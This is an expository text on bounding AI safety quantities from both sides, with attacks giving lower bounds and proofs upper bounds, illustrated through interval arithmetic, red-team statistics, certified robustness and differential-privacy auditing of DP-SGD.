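# Lower Bounds from Attacks and Upper Bounds from Proofs in AI Safety Claims

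## What it means to bound a harm from both sides

Many claims about the safety of an AI system are about a number, such as the amount a trained model reveals about the people in its training data, the share of images that an attacker can alter so that a classifier gets them wrong, or the probability that a chatbot helps someone build a weapon. Researchers can rarely compute such a number exactly, so they bound it from both sides, using successful attacks to show that it is at least some value and proofs to show that it is at most some other value.

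Research on differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a model may reveal about any one person, routinely produces both upper and lower bounds, which few other safety claims have. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, describe how a calculation called accounting supplies the upper bound and experimental attacks, called audits, supply the lower one.

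Part of the reason is that the two figures require very different evidence. One successful attack shows that a failure exists, but a thousand unsuccessful ones cannot rule failures out, because the next may work. Dijkstra (1972) argued in *The Humble Programmer* that testing ordinary software is a good way to find bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence", and that only a convincing proof of correctness can raise confidence in a program by much.

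Testing alone can prove the absence of bugs if the tester tries every possible input, an exception that the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. This is little help for language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^50 different prompts of ten fragments each.

An attack may also fail because of flaws in the attack rather than because the model is robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a model can falsely appear robust because the attacker's search is badly set up, the signals that guide the search are hidden, or the attack is too weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns about red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, especially when the testers had little access or few resources.

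### The worst case as a supremum

Let A be the set of everything an attacker may do: all the prompts they could type, all the small changes they could make to an image, all the datasets they could tamper with. For each choice a in A, let h(a) be the harm that follows. The harm quantity is the worst case,

H = sup { h(a) : a in A },

where "sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that h(a) never exceeds. It is the maximum whenever a maximum exists. The more general word covers cases in which the harm creeps ever closer to some value without reaching it.

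Measuring h(a) for any single attack a gives a lower bound L, since the worst case H is at least as bad as any one case. A weak attack still gives a valid lower bound, but a small one. An upper bound U requires showing that h(a) ≤ U for every a in A, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Together these give L ≤ H ≤ U, and the gap is U − L. A two-sided claim is a safety claim that states both numbers for one precisely defined harm quantity.

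*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives such a pair of bounds for image classifiers. The harm it bounds is the worst-case loss, a score for how wrong the classifier's output can become when an attacker may change each pixel slightly. An attack gives a lower bound on this loss, and a proof gives an upper bound. Bounds are useful here because computing the loss exactly is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can take exponentially long.

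*Interval analysis* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) traces the idea of bounding a quantity from both sides to Archimedes, who drew polygons inside and outside a circle of radius 1. The areas of the inner polygons are lower bounds on π, those of the outer polygons are upper bounds, and both improve as the polygons gain sides. Archimedes could tighten both bounds with the same construction, but in AI safety the attack and the proof usually rest on unrelated techniques, so one bound can stop improving while the other gets tighter.

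### A worked example

Suppose the attacker picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the harm is h(x) = x − x². The true maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.5, but assume nobody knows this.

The attacker's side is quick. Trying x = 0.4 gives 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24, so the worst case is at least 0.24.

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound. It replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, then calculates with the ranges. Here x and x² both lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the smallest value in the range for x² from the largest value in the range for x gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the harm is at most 1. This bound is correct but loose, because the method treats the two terms separately and so allows x to be 1 while x² is 0.

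Splitting the range into pieces restores some of the link between x and x². On the piece from 0 to 0.5, the bound is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. On the piece from 0.5 to 1, x is at most 1 and x² is at least 0.25, so the bound is 0.75. The worst case lies in one of the pieces, so the larger bound, 0.75, holds for the whole range. With four equal pieces, the bounds are 0.25, 0.4375, 0.5 and 0.4375, so the harm is at most 0.5.

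| Pieces | Upper bound | Lower bound (from x = 0.4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The function is the same in every row and only the amount of computation differs, so a wide gap between the bounds reflects the state of knowledge rather than the harm itself.

For any even number k of pieces, the upper bound is 0.25 + 1/k. This agrees with a general theorem for interval arithmetic, by which the overestimate shrinks at least in proportion to 1/k. Alefeld and Mayer give the theorem and use the same function as an example. Checking all the pieces takes little computation with one variable, but cutting each of n ranges into k pieces produces k^n boxes to check. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables, so merely halving each range would produce 2^784 boxes.

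A better argument can replace all that computation. We can rewrite x − x² as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)². A square is never negative, so the harm is at most 0.25. Since x now occurs only once, there is also no link between occurrences to lose. Alefeld and Mayer state the general rule that, for a continuous function, interval arithmetic gives the exact range if each variable occurs only once in the expression. Few expressions can be rewritten this way.

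### Sound bounds and tight bounds

A method is sound if its bounds are never wrong when its assumptions hold. Interval arithmetic is sound. It gave upper bounds of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for a quantity whose true value is 0.25, and all three are correct. A bound is tight if it is close to the true value, so the lower bound of 0.24 is tight and the upper bound of 1 is loose.

You can't tell from a single bound how tight it is. An attacker who happened to try x = 0.5 would have found the exact worst case, but could not have known it until a proof established an upper bound equal to the harm the attack found.

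Loose bounds matter most when harm must stay within a limit. Suppose a regulator tolerates harm up to 0.6. Four pieces are enough to prove that h complies. Two pieces prove only that the harm is at most 0.75, which doesn't settle whether h complies, even though it does. If the limit were 0.2, the single attack at x = 0.4 would show a violation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verification algorithm sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. The two-piece calculation is sound but incomplete. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a system is dangerous, just as a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe.

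### What a bound takes for granted

Every bound depends on a set A, which the threat model fixes by specifying what the attacker can see, change and compute. Changing the threat model therefore changes H. If the attacker in the worked example may only choose x up to 0.3, the worst case falls to 0.21. The proof that h is at most 0.5 still holds because it covered a larger set, but the attack at x = 0.4 no longer gives a lower bound because the attacker can't choose that value.

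In general, an upper bound against a strong attacker also holds for every weaker one, and a lower bound from a weak attacker also holds for every stronger one, but neither holds in reverse. Cebere and colleagues study an example in privacy, where the standard proofs let the attacker see every intermediate version of a model during training, while many real attackers see only the finished model. If the proof assumes the first attacker and the experiment uses the second, the gap between the two results reflects both uncertainty about H and the difference between the attackers.

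A bound also needs a specification, an exact and checkable statement of what counts as a failure. For x − x², the formula is the specification. For a chatbot, there is no formula for "harmful", so a person or another model has to judge each answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that a stricter judge, who also flags borderline answers, will measure a higher rate of harm in the same model. The measured rate also depends on how testers chose their prompts and how hard they tried to get harmful answers. Two teams can therefore publish different figures for the same model without either being wrong, and their figures are not bounds on the same number.

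Once the threat model and specification are fixed, a certificate is a proof, for one model or one input, that no failure exists within the stated set. The four lines of arithmetic above certify that h never exceeds 0.5 between 0 and 1, and anyone can check them without running an attack. Some certificates have a small chance of being wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on how much security such certificates actually provide, separates exact methods, such as carrying intervals through a neural network layer by layer, from high-probability methods, which draw random samples from the model and give certificates that hold only with a stated confidence.

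### Bounds from repeated trials

Sampling can also bound a failure rate directly. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, a clean run of that length would have a probability of about 0.004%. If the rate were 0.1%, the probability would be 37%, and a clean run would surprise nobody. Somewhere in between lies the rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%. That rate is the upper limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact method for such counts. With no failures in N trials and 95% confidence it is

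U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which for N = 1,000 comes to 0.3%. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

A stricter claim requires more trials without an error. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to false alarms from software that detects machine-written text, and calculates that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 error-free trials. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, Kaur gives a limit of 0.57% after a run with no failures.

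When failures do occur, the interval also has a lower end, which is the rate below which that many failures or more would be improbable. Five failures in 1,000 trials give a range from about 0.16% to 1.16%, with the 5% chance of error split between the two ends. Attackers need the lower end when their attack works only some of the time, because the harm h(a) is then itself a probability. Five successes in 1,000 attempts support a lower bound of about 0.16% on that probability, not 0.5%.

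If testers see no failures, the lower bound is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a major limitation of the method for language models, because harmful answers can be so rare that getting a lower bound above zero would take an enormous number of samples.

The 95% confidence level means that if testers repeat the whole procedure many times, the limit they state will be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of cases. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being under 0.3%. As *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes, testers must fix the number of trials in advance, and the trials must be independent. Testers therefore cannot count a thousand rewordings of ten basic prompts as a thousand independent trials.

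The test differs from a proof most in what it bounds. The 0.3% limit applies to the average failure rate over inputs like those in the test, not to the worst case over everything an attacker might type. A model can stay under 0.3% on average and still fail every time for the one person who knows the right prompt. Kaur considers whether any method of prompting can make a model produce a dangerous output, and shows that a clean test barely changes the odds that one can, however many prompts the test contains. A reproduced dangerous output, from a procedure that raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, multiplies those odds by a hundred.

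### Why some papers seem to have the bounds reversed

Research on image classifiers mostly reports accuracy, where larger is better, so a proof gives the lower bound and an attack gives the upper one. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026), the quantity being bounded is true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that no permitted alteration can break. The share that a verifier certifies is a lower bound on it. If an attack breaks a share E of the inputs, then 1 − E is an upper bound.

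Subtracting robust accuracy from 1 gives an error rate, so an upper bound on accuracy becomes a lower bound on error, and a lower bound on accuracy becomes an upper bound on error. In one test on images of handwritten digits, robust accuracy was at most 48%. A fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs, and a slower, more precise one certified 22%. Running the two in sequence certified 36%, more than the slower one alone, because the slower one often failed to reach an answer.

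| Accuracy as reported | The same figure as harm (share of inputs not robust) |
|---|---|
| At most 48% | At least 52% |
| At least 14% (fast verifier) | At most 86% |
| At least 22% (slower verifier) | At most 78% |
| At least 36% (both in sequence) | At most 64% |

Combining the verifiers cut the gap from 26 percentage points to 12, on the same network and the same images.

The direction also reverses for the certified radius, the distance within which a proof rules out any harmful alteration of an input. A larger radius is safer, so a proven minimum radius counts as an upper bound on harm. From here on, all bounds are on harm, so a larger value is always worse. A lower bound is a value that the harm is shown to reach, and an upper bound is a value that it provably does not exceed. A certified accuracy of 36% therefore counts as an upper bound of 64% on the error rate, whatever the original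 paper calls it.

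## Privacy: the proof and the attack bound the same number

Differential privacy is a property of a randomized algorithm, such as a procedure for training a model, and not of any single model that comes out of it. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one has an extra record. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

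Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Either dataset can be D, so adding your record can't raise or lower the probability of any outcome by much more than a factor of e^ε.

That factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 3,000 for ε = 8. Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 training runs without your data, an attacker who looks at the trained model wrongly concludes that your data was used. Leaving δ aside, the attacker can then reach that conclusion in at most 2.7 of every 10,000 runs with your data if ε is 1, and in at most about 3,000 if ε is 8. Developers accept values like 8 because stronger privacy reduces accuracy. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results up to 2022 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The best accuracy was 60% with ε around 1, and getting above 80% took an ε of around 8. Models trained without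 privacy protection exceed 99%.

The other parameter, δ, is an allowance for outcomes that break the limit. It has to be very small because a procedure that did nothing but publish each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Abadi, Chu and colleagues therefore prefer a δ below 1 divided by the number of records (*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, 2016). Audits often use δ = 0.00001.

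For a fixed δ, the true ε is the smallest value for which the inequality always holds. Modi and colleagues write it as a supremum over neighbouring datasets and over events, where an event means that the output falls in some set S:

ε* = ln sup over D, D′ sup over S of (Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − δ) / Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

This is the worst case H of the previous section, with an attack a that consists of two neighbouring datasets and a set S. In general, we can only bound the value, because finding it exactly for an arbitrary algorithm is provably intractable, as Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea point out in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020).

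An upper bound and a lower bound apply to the same ε only if both use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Some papers define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one, and the resulting values of ε can differ by a constant factor.

### How DP-SGD limits one person's influence

A neural network learns in many small steps. Each training example has a loss, which measures how badly the network does on that example. The loss has a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction to change the network's parameters that would raise the loss fastest. At each step, ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

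The obvious way to make this private would be to train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues decided against it. Nobody has a useful, tight description of how the finished parameters depend on one example, and enough noise to cover the worst conceivable dependence would ruin the model. They control the influence of each example during training instead, with an algorithm called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step goes as follows:

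1. Sampling. Each example enters the batch independently with a small probability q, for instance 1%.
2. Clipping. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Noise. The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients and adds to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
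4. Update. The parameters move against this noisy sum, as in ordinary training.

Clipping comes before summing because it has to limit each example's contribution separately. After clipping, adding or removing any one person's example moves the sum by at most C. The noise is scaled to σ times C, so σ alone determines how well the noise hides the example in a single step.

### Accounting turns the steps into an upper bound

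The worst case for one step is an example whose gradient has length exactly C and points in a direction the attacker knows. Along that direction, the noisy sum comes from one of two bell curves with the same width, whose centres are C apart. With σ = 4, the centres are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. If the example is certain to take part in the step, this gives ε ≈ 0.93 for δ = 0.00001.

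Accounting combines such values over the whole training run. Adding them up, the crudest method, gives ε = 93 for 100 steps and a δ 100 times larger. The true ε is much smaller, because the noise helps the attacker in some steps and misleads them in others. For Gaussian noise, the distance between the two curves grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps it is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to an ε of about 13 with δ still at 0.00001.

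Random sampling lowers the figure further, since in most steps the example plays no part and the attacker doesn't know which steps those are. The calculation is then harder. Abadi and colleagues solved it by following the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an output with the example and its probability without. The loss is random because the output is. Their method, the moments accountant, bounds for each step the quantity

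α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ × privacy loss)],

where E is the average over the noise and λ is any positive number. These bounds simply add up over the steps. At the end, the smallest value of exp(α(λ) − λε) over all λ gives a valid δ for any chosen ε. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, this proves an ε of about 1.26. The best general-purpose theorem of the time gave 9.34 for exactly the same training run.

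For accurate neural networks the choice of method matters even more. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that plain addition gives bounds far above 10,000, while better accounting proves a bound of less than 10 for the same algorithm. Newer methods track the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically and are sometimes even tighter.

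These proofs assume a very strong attacker, who sees every intermediate model, knows the full training procedure, and may control all the other training data. The attacker doesn't see the noise or which batches contained the example. Cebere and colleagues add that the accounting doesn't assume a fixed set of data points. It covers every sequence of gradients, each of length at most C, including sequences that perhaps no real photograph or sentence could produce.

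The proof also requires independent sampling in step 1. Many programs instead shuffle the data, cut it into batches of equal size and report the ε that independent sampling would have given. Modi and colleagues call this ε a heuristic bound because the theorem doesn't formally apply to the program that ran.

### An audit step by step

An audit chooses one pair of neighbouring datasets and one set S, and estimates the two probabilities by experiment. Jagielski and colleagues set out the statistics of this for DP-SGD. In its basic form an audit has six steps:

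1. Choose a dataset and a canary, an extra example that the model will probably memorize. Nasr and colleagues got their strongest results from finished models with blank images and with images that had the wrong label.
2. Train many models with the canary and equally many without it, drawing new noise each time.
3. Apply a membership test to each model. The simplest test computes the model's loss on the canary and guesses "present" if the loss is below a threshold.
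4. Count the detections, meaning models trained with the canary for which the test guesses "present", and the false alarms, meaning models trained without it for which the test guesses the same.
5. Put confidence limits on the two rates. The audit needs a lower limit on the true positive rate (TPR), the probability of a detection, and an upper limit on the false positive rate (FPR), the probability of a false alarm. The Clopper-Pearson method gives both.
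6. Convert the limits into a lower bound on ε.

The conversion takes one line. Let S be the set of all models for which the test guesses "present". Then TPR is the probability of S with the canary and FPR its probability without, so the definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models on each side and gets 500 detections and no false alarms. With 95% confidence, the absence of false alarms shows only that the false positive rate is at most 0.3%, and the 500 detections show that the true positive rate is at least 47.3%. The bound is therefore ln(0.473/0.003), or about 5.1, whereas the raw rates would give ln(0.5/0), which is infinite. A perfect attack, with 1,000 detections and no false alarms, gives about 5.8. No attack can give a higher bound with this number of runs, even against an algorithm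 with no privacy at all.

Each of these limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the audit as a whole has only 90% confidence. To reach 95% overall, *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) splits the permitted 5% error evenly between the two limits, giving each 97.5% confidence.

| Detections in 1,000 | False alarms in 1,000 | Bound on ε, each limit at 95% | Bound on ε, each limit at 97.5% |
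|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 500 | 0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Ten false alarms reduce the auditor's lower bound on ε by almost 2, while going from 500 detections to 200 reduces it by about 1. A good test therefore guesses "present" only when the evidence is strong.

The highest ε an audit can show grows only with the logarithm of the number of models trained, so training ten times as many raises it by 2.3. Even a perfect attack would need about 9,000 models on each of the two datasets to show an ε of 8 with each confidence limit at 95%, and nobody can afford to train that many large models.

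A second formula follows from letting S be the models for which the test guesses "absent":

ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / FNR),

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the probability of missing a canary that is present. It suits a test that almost never misses but raises many false alarms. Auditors compute both and keep the larger. They may also plant k copies of the canary to make it easier to detect. For δ = 0 they then have to divide the result by k, because the two datasets differ in k records.

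An auditor must also decide which attacker to imitate. Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" to mean different things, so Modi and colleagues classify attackers by what they see and what they control. In a full-state audit, the attacker sees every intermediate model, while in a hidden-state audit they see only the last one. In a gradient-space audit, the attacker chooses the canary's gradient, while in an input-space audit they must supply an actual image or text. Accounting covers the strongest combination, full state and gradient space, so a lower bound from any weaker attacker may be very loose.

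### Thresholds and stopping times

If an auditor tries every possible threshold on the finished runs and reports the largest bound, part of that bound is due to luck. Nasr and colleagues do this and acknowledge that it is "technically not valid" but has become common. Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed earlier audits and found that, without a correction, the lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bounds up to four times as often as the stated confidence allows. Valid methods gave lower bounds that were 5% to 93% smaller.

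One remedy is to choose the threshold on some of the models and count detections and false alarms on the rest. If the auditor uses half of the 1,000 models on each side to choose the threshold, the highest lower bound a perfect attack can give at 95% overall confidence falls from 5.6 to 4.9. Another remedy is to fix a list of thresholds beforehand and make each confidence limit stricter, so that all of them hold at once. With 100 thresholds, the maximum is 4.8. An auditor who knows a good threshold in advance can use it alone and keep the maximum of 5.6.

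The number of runs is a similar problem, because in the standard method the auditor has to fix it before starting. Too few runs leave the audit inconclusive, and too many waste computation. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that lets the auditor check after every run. To test a claimed pair (ε, δ), the auditor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each new pair of outputs, one from each dataset, multiplies the score by a factor that is large if the outputs differ more than the claim allows. If the claim is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. Once it reaches 20, the auditor can stop and reject the claim. This amounts to a lower bound, since the true ε must then be larger than the claimed one. In the paper's experiments, this method cut the number of samples needed from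 50,000 to a few hundred.

### Using the shape of the noise

The direct conversion needs so many runs because it uses only two rates and assumes nothing about how the algorithm works. But auditors of DP-SGD know that its noise is Gaussian.

To use that knowledge, they need a fuller description of privacy than a single (ε, δ) pair. An algorithm satisfies f-differential privacy, or f-DP, if for all neighbouring datasets, every attack with false positive rate α has a false negative rate of at least f(α). An (ε, δ) pair corresponds to one particular lower bound f, made of straight lines. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that such a pair is a poor summary of DP-SGD, whose protection is a curve with a different δ for every ε.

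In Gaussian differential privacy, the curve comes from the task of telling apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart. The single number μ then fixes everything, and an audit can estimate it with

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where both rates are upper confidence limits and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A second formula gives the δ that belongs to each ε:

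δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x.

For example, in a single step of DP-SGD with σ = 0.6 and no sampling, the curves are 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to ε = 8 for δ = 0.00001. With the threshold halfway between the centres, the best test has false alarm and miss rates of about 20% each. In 1,000 trials on each side, the auditor can expect around 202 false alarms and 202 misses, so with 97.5% confidence each rate is at most 22.8%. From these counts, the direct formula gives ε ≥ 1.2, while the Gaussian formula gives μ ≥ 1.49 and therefore ε ≥ 7.0.

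More trials at the same threshold would hardly help the direct formula, which cannot exceed 1.4 there. To reach 8 with it, the auditor would have to move the threshold far into the tail of the curve, where a false alarm happens about once in 110 million trials and a detection about 4 times in 100,000. The Gaussian formula gets the probability of such rare events from common ones, much as you can estimate how many people are over two metres tall from the average height and the spread. Nasr and colleagues saw the same difference in experiments in a worst-case setting, where the direct formula became tight only with 100 million observations and the Gaussian one was tight with 1,000.

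They also get more observations from each training run. Their attacker sees every step, so at each one they measure how far the noisy gradient points in the canary's direction, once with the canary and once without. This gives a lower bound on the privacy loss of a single step, and they combine these bounds over all steps using the same mathematics that accounting uses for upper bounds. The method needs only two training runs, but it works only if the attacker sees the intermediate steps, and auditing single steps can miss mistakes in how the program samples its batches.

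The extra strength comes from an assumption that can fail. Modi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the algorithm includes a record with probability one half and then adds Gaussian noise. When the dataset contains the record, the output comes from an equal mixture of two bell curves, and they prove that no value of μ describes how hard it is to tell this mixture from a single curve. The assumption can also fail when the attacker sees only the final output. In both situations, which are the usual ones in practice, the Gaussian formula gives an approximation that may be very good but lacks the direct formula's guarantee. When the noise is Gaussian but the sampling is random, auditors can replace the Gaussian curve with one computed numerically for the actual algorithm.

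### Auditing in one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single training run instead of many runs. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for example using the model's loss, then guesses "present" for the highest scores and "absent" for the lowest, and skips the rest. The more guesses are right, the less private the training was.

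Their limit on the number of right guesses is easiest to see for δ = 0. Before anyone looks at the model, the odds that a given canary is present are 1 to 1. Differential privacy says that the model is at most e^ε times as probable with the canary as without it, so seeing the model can move the odds to e^ε to 1 at most. A guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

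All the scores come from the same model, so the guesses are not independent, and an ordinary confidence interval would be invalid. But the limit on the probability of guessing each canary correctly holds even if the attacker knows which of the earlier canaries were present. The number of right guesses is therefore no more likely to exceed any given value than a binomial count with one trial per guess and success rate e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

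Suppose the auditor guesses all of 1,000 canaries and gets 880 right. A guesser with a true accuracy below 86.2% would have less than a 5% chance of doing that well. Setting e^ε/(1 + e^ε) equal to 0.862 gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.862/0.138), or about 1.8, with 95% confidence. Using the observed 88% instead would give 2.0, but with no allowance for chance. If all 1,000 guesses were right, the bound would be 5.8, the same maximum as for 1,000 models on each side.

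Guessing only on the clearest cases can raise the bound. If the auditor guesses on the 100 clearest and gets them all right, the bound is 3.5, even though 100 right guesses are far fewer than 880. As with thresholds, the auditor has to choose the number of guesses before seeing the scores or correct for choosing it afterward.

When δ is above zero, the probability of a high count can exceed the binomial probability by at most 2mδ, where m is the number of canaries. With 1,000 canaries and δ = 0.00001, that is 0.02. Even if we subtract the full 0.02 from the permitted 5% error probability, 880 right guesses still give a lower bound on ε of about 1.8.

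The binomial limit is exact for randomized response, an algorithm that reports each coin flip truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise instead, which typically leaves an attacker with fewer right guesses at the same ε, so counting guesses tends to understate the true value. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets larger bounds by using the canaries' scores instead of counting guesses. Each score adds up small noisy signals from thousands of steps, and such sums are close to Gaussian. The paper fits one bell curve to the scores of the canaries that were present and another to the scores of those that were absent, then reports the smallest ε compatible with the statistical uncertainty about the two curves.

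This analysis, too, relies on assumptions, neither of which the guess-counting method needs. The other training examples must not push the model in the canary's direction, and the canary's gradient must have the full length C at every step. An auditor who dictates the gradient can guarantee the second condition but has to check the first by experiment.

### Why privacy suits two-sided claims

The upper bound in privacy can be proved without understanding the neural network. The people who design the training procedure add the noise, so they know its distribution exactly, and clipping limits the change that the noise has to hide. The proof compares two bell curves whose width and distance apart they chose. It holds regardless of how many layers the network has, what it learned or how oddly its loss behaves. Designers can also choose the ε they want and calculate how much noise it requires.

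The proof also covers future attacks. Anything an attacker computes from the output of a differentially private algorithm has at least the same privacy guarantee as the output itself, regardless of the attacker's method, computing power or outside information.

The auditor decides whether the canary goes into the training data, so each of the attacker's guesses can be marked right or wrong without any judgment about whether the attack succeeded. The false positive and false negative rates then enter the same inequality that defines ε. However, the audit tests a program rather than the algorithm the proof describes, and auditors have caught programs that did not add the noise their proofs assumed.

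## How close privacy audits have come to the proven limit

In 2020, nobody knew whether the proven ε of DP-SGD was close to the true ε. Better accounting had already reduced the upper bound by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with adding up the ε of each training step, and further mathematical work might have reduced it by a similar factor. Jagielski and colleagues made another reduction of that size unlikely by finding lower bounds within about a factor of ten of the upper bounds.

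Earlier attacks had given bounds about ten times lower. Many planted training examples with very large gradients, which clipping shortens. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, one such attack never gave a lower bound on ε above 0.11, even when training added no noise and so had no proven limit. Jagielski and colleagues instead found the direction in which the model's parameters vary least and pushed the model that way, so that even a clipped gradient stood out.

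### Audits up to 2024

In 2021, Nasr and other researchers closed nearly all of the gap between audit results and the proven limit, but only in an extreme case. According to a later paper by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker in that audit could choose the whole dataset and used an empty one, so the model trained either on the canary alone or on nothing. The audit also took thousands of training runs. Their 2023 method came about as close with ordinary datasets and only two training runs, using an attacker that sees every step and inserts gradients.

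Results were much weaker for an attacker who sees only the finished model and has to supply an actual image. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports that the earlier record on CIFAR-10, by Nasr and colleagues, was a lower bound of about 1.6 against a proven ε of 8. The paper improves on that record by choosing the model's initial parameters. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any initial parameters, so an auditor may pick those that help the attacker most.

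Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained a network without privacy on half of the data, then trained it with DP-SGD on the other half. After the first stage, the network already handled ordinary images well, so their gradients were small and the canary, a blank image, stood out. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this pre-training cut the average gradient length from 1.00 to 0.51, and the lower bound rose from 3.41 to 6.48, against a proven ε of 10. On CIFAR-10, the lower bound rose from 0.69 to 4.96.

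These figures are averages over five audits, each with only 100 models trained with the canary and 100 without. That is too few to show an ε of 10 even with a perfect attack. For δ = 0.00001, an ε of 10 corresponds to two bell curves 2 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them gives error rates of about 16%. With 16 errors in 100 models on each side, the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound on ε of only 6.3 at 95% confidence. So the gap between 6.48 and 10 on MNIST may be due more to the small number of models than to any weakness in the attack. At a proven ε of 1, even a perfect attack on so few models would typically fail to show an ε above 0, and the audits gave 0.08 on MNIST and 0 on CIFAR-10.

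The figures also make audits look somewhat better than they are. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the same models to choose the threshold and to count the attack's errors, which they acknowledge is not technically valid. When they trained only the last layer of a larger network, one audit gave a lower bound of 1.37, above the proven ε of 1. They attribute this to random variation, but the choice of threshold may have contributed. They also trained on all the data at every step instead of on random batches, which makes auditing easier.

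Steinke and colleagues reduced the audit to a single training run, but their method gave looser bounds. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that when the attacker sees only the finished model's loss, the method gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.3 on CIFAR-10, against a proven upper bound of 4.

### 6.65 against 8 in one run

In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues came much closer to the proven limit with a single training run. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with 5,000 canaries and a proven ε of 8. Their attacker sees every step and inserts gradients, each confined to a single parameter of the model. Counting correct guesses, as Steinke and colleagues do, gave a lower bound of 3.33. A refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, which uses the whole trade-off curve of f-DP, gave 4.70. Fitting two bell curves to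 the canaries' scores gave 6.65. The attacker has the same powers in all three cases, so the improvement comes from the statistical methods.

The result depends on the training settings. With batches of about 1,000 images instead of 4,000, each canary appears in fewer steps, and the bound falls to 4.52.

The 6.65 also depends on more assumptions than the 3.33, because Agrawal and colleagues prove their 95% confidence only when the scores of present canaries follow one normal distribution and those of absent canaries follow another. Under their assumptions about the gradients, the scores of absent canaries are exactly normal. The score of a present canary is only approximately normal, because each step adds noise plus either C or 0, depending on whether the canary is in the batch, and the sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of steps grows.

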